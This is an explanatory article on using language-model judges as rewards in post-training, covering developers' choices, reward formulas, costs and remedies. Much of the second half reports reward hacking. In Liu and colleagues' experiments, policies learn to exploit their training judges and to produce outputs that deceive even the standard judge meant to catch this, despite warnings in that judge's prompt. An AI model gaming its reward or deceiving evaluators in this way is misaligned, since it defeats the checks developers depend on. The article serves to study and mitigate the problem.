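| Tulu 3, OLMo 2 | GPT-4o | Prompted, proprietary | Labelled pairs for DPO |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | GPT-4.1 | Prompted, proprietary | Labelled some of the pairs for DPO |
| Olmo 3 | Qwen3 32B | Prompted, open | Scored chat answers in reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3 235B | Fine-tuned judge | Supplied rewards in a separate chat stage |
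| Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3 235B | Fine-tuned judge | Supplied rewards throughout, then in a final chat stage |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Fine-tuned judge | Trained a chat specialist that then taught the main model |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | New version of Ultra's judge | Fine-tuned judge | Trained a chat specialist that then taught the main model |
| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | Fine-tuned judge | Compared answers with references |

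Developers have moved away from proprietary graders, but not always to fine-tuned ones. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an ordinary Qwen3 32B with thinking mode off scored each chat answer from 0 to 1, using a reference answer where one existed. Chat made up 20% of the prompts for the reasoning model and 29% for the Instruct model, and programs graded the rest.

None of the steps in the table uses a scalar reward model. NVIDIA's developers cite earlier findings that generative judges generalize better to new material than scalar reward models, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. They use fine-tuned judges mainly for human preferences. They prompted general open models instead to check answers about long documents for Nemotron 3 Nano, and maths and science answers for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

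Nemotron 3 Nano's judge learned by GRPO from human preferences and some synthetic safety data. It discusses two answers, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its own training reward subtracts its errors:

R = −10F − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge outputs 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2. Nemotron 3 Super's judge also takes written principles as input, so NVIDIA could specify how the policy should handle topics such as safety and its own identity.

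A better grader doesn't guarantee a better policy. When Olmo 3's developers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the grader and used newer models to write the answers, the policy's benchmark average after DPO barely changed, from 55.5 to 55.4. The answers were probably all too good for the policy to learn much from the grader's choices. The average rose to 57.4 when the developers included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Pairs made without a judge, by treating a large model's answer as better than a small model's, gave 57.6. Combining the two kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

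### How verdicts become rewards

GRPO needs a score for each answer in a group, which a pointwise judge supplies directly. Olmo 3 subtracts the group's average from each score and discards groups in which every score is the same. Unlike standard GRPO, it does not then divide by the standard deviation, so a judge whose scores are close together gives a weak signal.

With a pairwise judge, the reward can be an answer's win rate against the rest of its group:

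r(yᵢ) = wins of yᵢ / (G − 1)

G is the number of answers in the group. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The group's average win rate is always 0.5, however good the answers are, so developers need to compare the policy with a fixed baseline to see whether it is improving.

Comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 judgments, which grows roughly with the square of the group size.

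| Method | Judgments for 8 answers | Judgments for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each with one fixed answer | 8 | 16 |
| Compare neighbours in a circle | 8 | 16 |
| Compare all pairs in one order | 28 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | 56 | 240 |

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one when they used groups of eight.

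NVIDIA reduced the number of comparisons for Nemotron 3 Nano by arranging 16 answers in a circle and comparing each with the next. Every answer is shown first in one comparison and second in the other, which offsets position bias, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If two answers get the same score, the ranking is used to adjust both. For example, if both get a 4 and the ranking is 2, the first answer's score becomes 4 + (3.5 − 2) = 5.5 and the second's becomes 4 − (3.5 − 2) = 2.5. Comparing each answer with only two others matters less here than it would for win rates, because a poor answer that beats two worse neighbours can still get a low helpfulness score.

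Other teams chose different comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs of answers to get a more reliable signal. *MENLO* (2025), which trains models to write like native speakers, also averages each answer's scores over comparisons within a group of eight. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA compared every answer with a fixed one from Gemma 4 31B. Shopee uses an even simpler reward, which is 1 if the judge finds the answer at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise.

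The judge also needs its own hardware. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run a reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. *RLAR* (2026) used eight GPUs for training and eight older ones for the reward models. Judging probably takes a smaller share of the compute when the policy reasons at length. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, while their judge could write at most 2,048.

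A judge's rewards can also make the policy slower. Nemotron 3 Nano began to produce much longer reasoning during its chat training, although the judge was given only the final answers. NVIDIA added a small bonus for shorter reasoning and subtracted the same total from longer reasoning in the group. For three answers with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the adjustments would be +0.25, 0 and −0.25. A similar adjustment applies to the length of the final answer, and the shortest answers can get an extra bonus if their quality scores are near the top of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

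### Checking answers against a key

Even when a question has a known answer, a simple program can reject a correct response, such as "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) identifies differences in units as one cause of such errors. In one maths dataset, *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. A policy trained on those verdicts would get no reward for many of its right answers.

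FARE, the family of judges trained on 2.5 million samples, can check whether an answer matches the answer key in meaning. Its developers trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on questions from several subjects and tested the trained model on six maths, science and general knowledge benchmarks. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* gives the first and last averages in the table, and the others were calculated from the relative gains it reports.

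| Verifier used for rewards | Policy's average, % |
|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 |
| String matching | about 39.6 |
| General-Verifier, an earlier trained model | about 41.3 |
| FARE 8B | about 43.1 |
| FARE 20B | 45.2 |

Training with FARE 20B produced a reported relative gain of 14.1% over string matching, or about 5.6 points. That is still a large gain, because FARE 20B improved the policy about twice as much as string matching did. Its relative gain over General-Verifier was 9.4%. The six benchmarks have answer keys, so these results don't depend on how another judge model rates the policy's style.

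The comparison leaves out GPT-OSS-20B, the model FARE 20B started from, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from FARE's judge training. On VerifyBench-Hard, a separate test of checking answers against a key, untuned GPT-OSS-20B was right 83.6% of the time, FARE 20B 85.1%, and a rule-based program 32.5%. An untuned open model might therefore have provided most of the gain.

### Rewards for open-ended answers

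CE-RM, the 4B judge that writes its criteria from the question alone, scores each answer separately. Hu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 50,000 general prompts. The table gives scores on the first version of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a proprietary model, and on both parts of the second version.

| Judge used for rewards | Answers per prompt | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
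|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen3 8B) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| None (untrained Qwen3 14B) | – | 77.4 | 17.1 | 24.7 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| CE-RM 4B | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM 4B, average of four gradings | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 8 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Similar 4B judge, criteria not fixed | 8 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM 4B | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

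Training with CE-RM produced better policies than training with CompassJudger-1, a 2024 judge eight times CE-RM's size, although with four answers per prompt the difference on v0.1 is within the margin of error. The comparison with the similar 4B judge is more informative, and suggests that using the same criteria for every answer helps. Grading four answers four times each worked about as well as grading eight answers once each, which needs half as many gradings but twice as many answers from the policy.

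Rubric-RM, a judge that writes a rubric before grading, scores well on fixed tests. According to *OpenRubrics* (2025), the 8B version averaged 70.1, compared with 57.7 for an untuned Qwen3 8B that wrote its own rubrics and 61.7 for the best 7B judge. Its developers also used its verdicts to train policies by DPO, which tests a judge less severely than reinforcement learning does.

A bias toward long answers is one of the easiest judge errors for a policy to exploit. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a policy trained with a 3B reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Prompted judges gave these answers higher scores, but people often disliked them for being wordy and incomplete.

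### A controlled test of small judges

Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning judges train better policies than judges that write only a score. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality throughout, in five steps:

1. GPT-OSS-120B scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B learned by SFT to predict the scores without reasoning.
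3. Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B learned by SFT to copy the standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained further with GRPO.
4. The judges supplied GRPO rewards for three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps.
5. GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

In step 3, the GRPO reward for a readable score was 1 − (error)²/81, so a judge that was two points off received 0.95. This stage helped mainly with formatting, reducing the share of malformed judge outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

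Liu and colleagues used each judge's expected score as the reward for training policies. If a policy's score rises with its own judge but falls with the standard judge, the policy is probably exploiting its judge's errors. The next table gives each judge's agreement with the standard judge, corrected for chance and multiplied by 100, and what happened to the policies trained with it.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the standard judge |
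|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, SFT then GRPO | 85.94 | High at the end of training |
| 8B, reasoning, SFT then GRPO | 89.34 | High at the end of training |

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking, regardless of the judge's size. Most received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained on, while their scores from the standard judge fell. With larger judges, the standard judge's scores peaked higher and started falling later.

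The 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained on them improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly reached high scores from the standard judge too. Policies trained on the 1.7B reasoning judge declined, though less severely than those trained on the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

However, the high-scoring policies had learned to produce outputs that misled the standard judge too, so the reasoning judges had not prevented reward hacking and the measure meant to detect it had failed.

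The problem also appeared on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise 8B reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. The two Qwen policies scored lower.

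This makes CE-RM's gains on Arena-Hard less certain, since a policy can score high there by misleading the judge. CE-RM's policies trained for only 250 steps, stopping well before the step count at which scores rose sharply in Liu and colleagues' runs. That is some reason to trust the gains, although a training step isn't equivalent in the two projects. Because training was so short, the CE-RM experiment also can't show what longer training would do.

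Agreement with the standard judge on a fixed test poorly predicted these results. The non-reasoning 14B judge agreed with the standard judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet using them as rewards led to opposite outcomes. At 4B, the reasoning judge trained only by GRPO scored less than a point lower on agreement than the one that had first copied the standard judge's reasoning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the standard judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. But a judge that copies this reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so the same outputs would fool both. The GRPO-only judges may therefore be no easier to exploit, and may just make different errors from the standard judge. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because it measures a policy's quality only with a judge that the policy can deceive.

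The same problem affects the results on reasoning length. Judges that used about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse reward hacking than those that used about 200. Judges that used about 980 tokens led to the highest scores from the standard judge, but those scores came from deception, so they don't show that longer reasoning makes a judge safer.

The study covers small policies whose reward came entirely from small judges trained on one model's labels. NVIDIA's judges are much larger and were trained on human preferences. Nemotron 3 Nano's judge was also trained with GRPO, so the failure of 4B and 8B judges trained this way doesn't mean every such judge will fail.

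### Remedies

Rubrics did not stop policies trained on a fine-tuned judge from exploiting it in Liu and colleagues' experiment. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, which raised the agreement of an untuned 14B judge from 41.73 to 60.90 and that of the fine-tuned one from 87.82 to 89.72. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA averages the judge's scores on separate rubrics instead of asking for one overall score. It is unclear whether this makes the judge harder to exploit.

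A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's word choices move away from those of the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14B non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy, and reward hacking occurred at every one. Olmo 3's developers removed the penalty and report that this did not cause over-optimisation, but programs graded the responses to most of their prompts.

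Warning the judge did not work either. The standard judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues strengthened this warning in several ways, but the policy still deceived the judge.

Using an untuned judge limited the gains. When an untuned Qwen3 4B supplied the rewards with its thinking mode on, its scores for the policies soon rose, but the standard judge's scores rose little.

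While developing Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA found that larger policies were more likely to exploit a reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. Reasoning judges helped, but substantial failures remained. To make the judge as capable as the policy, NVIDIA built it from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself and gave it more training data. NVIDIA's experience fits the delay that Liu and colleagues saw with larger judges, but it comes from building one model, not from a controlled test. Using such a large judge also gives up much of the cost advantage of a small one.

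Developers can also update the grading during training. NVIDIA trained Ultra's chat specialist in several rounds. After each round, the developers tested the policy for weaknesses and collected data to address them. They could also change the principles in the judge's prompt without retraining the judge. Shopee instead froze its judge before training the policy. Developers could also keep retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers, as J-Zero does, but its results don't show whether this stops a policy from exploiting the judge.

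Mixing rewards has clearer benefits for a policy's general ability. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 kinds of task together because training on one kind alone made the model much worse at others. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA added judge-based rewards to training on instruction following and factual accuracy, to keep the policy from overfitting to those tasks. But the judge may be the only source of reward on a chat prompt, so adding maths problems doesn't directly correct the judge's errors there.

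A simpler precaution is to leave qualities the judge grades poorly out of the reward. *MENLO* trained the policy only on fluency and tone after finding that its judges struggled to assess facts about local matters.

Developers also need to read the policy's answers. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception this way, after both the training judge and the standard judge had given the answers high scores. When choosing the final Instruct model, Olmo 3's developers read sample answers and checked their length as well as comparing benchmark averages. Reading a hundred answers takes a few hours, which is little compared with a training run that occupies 64 GPUs for five days.
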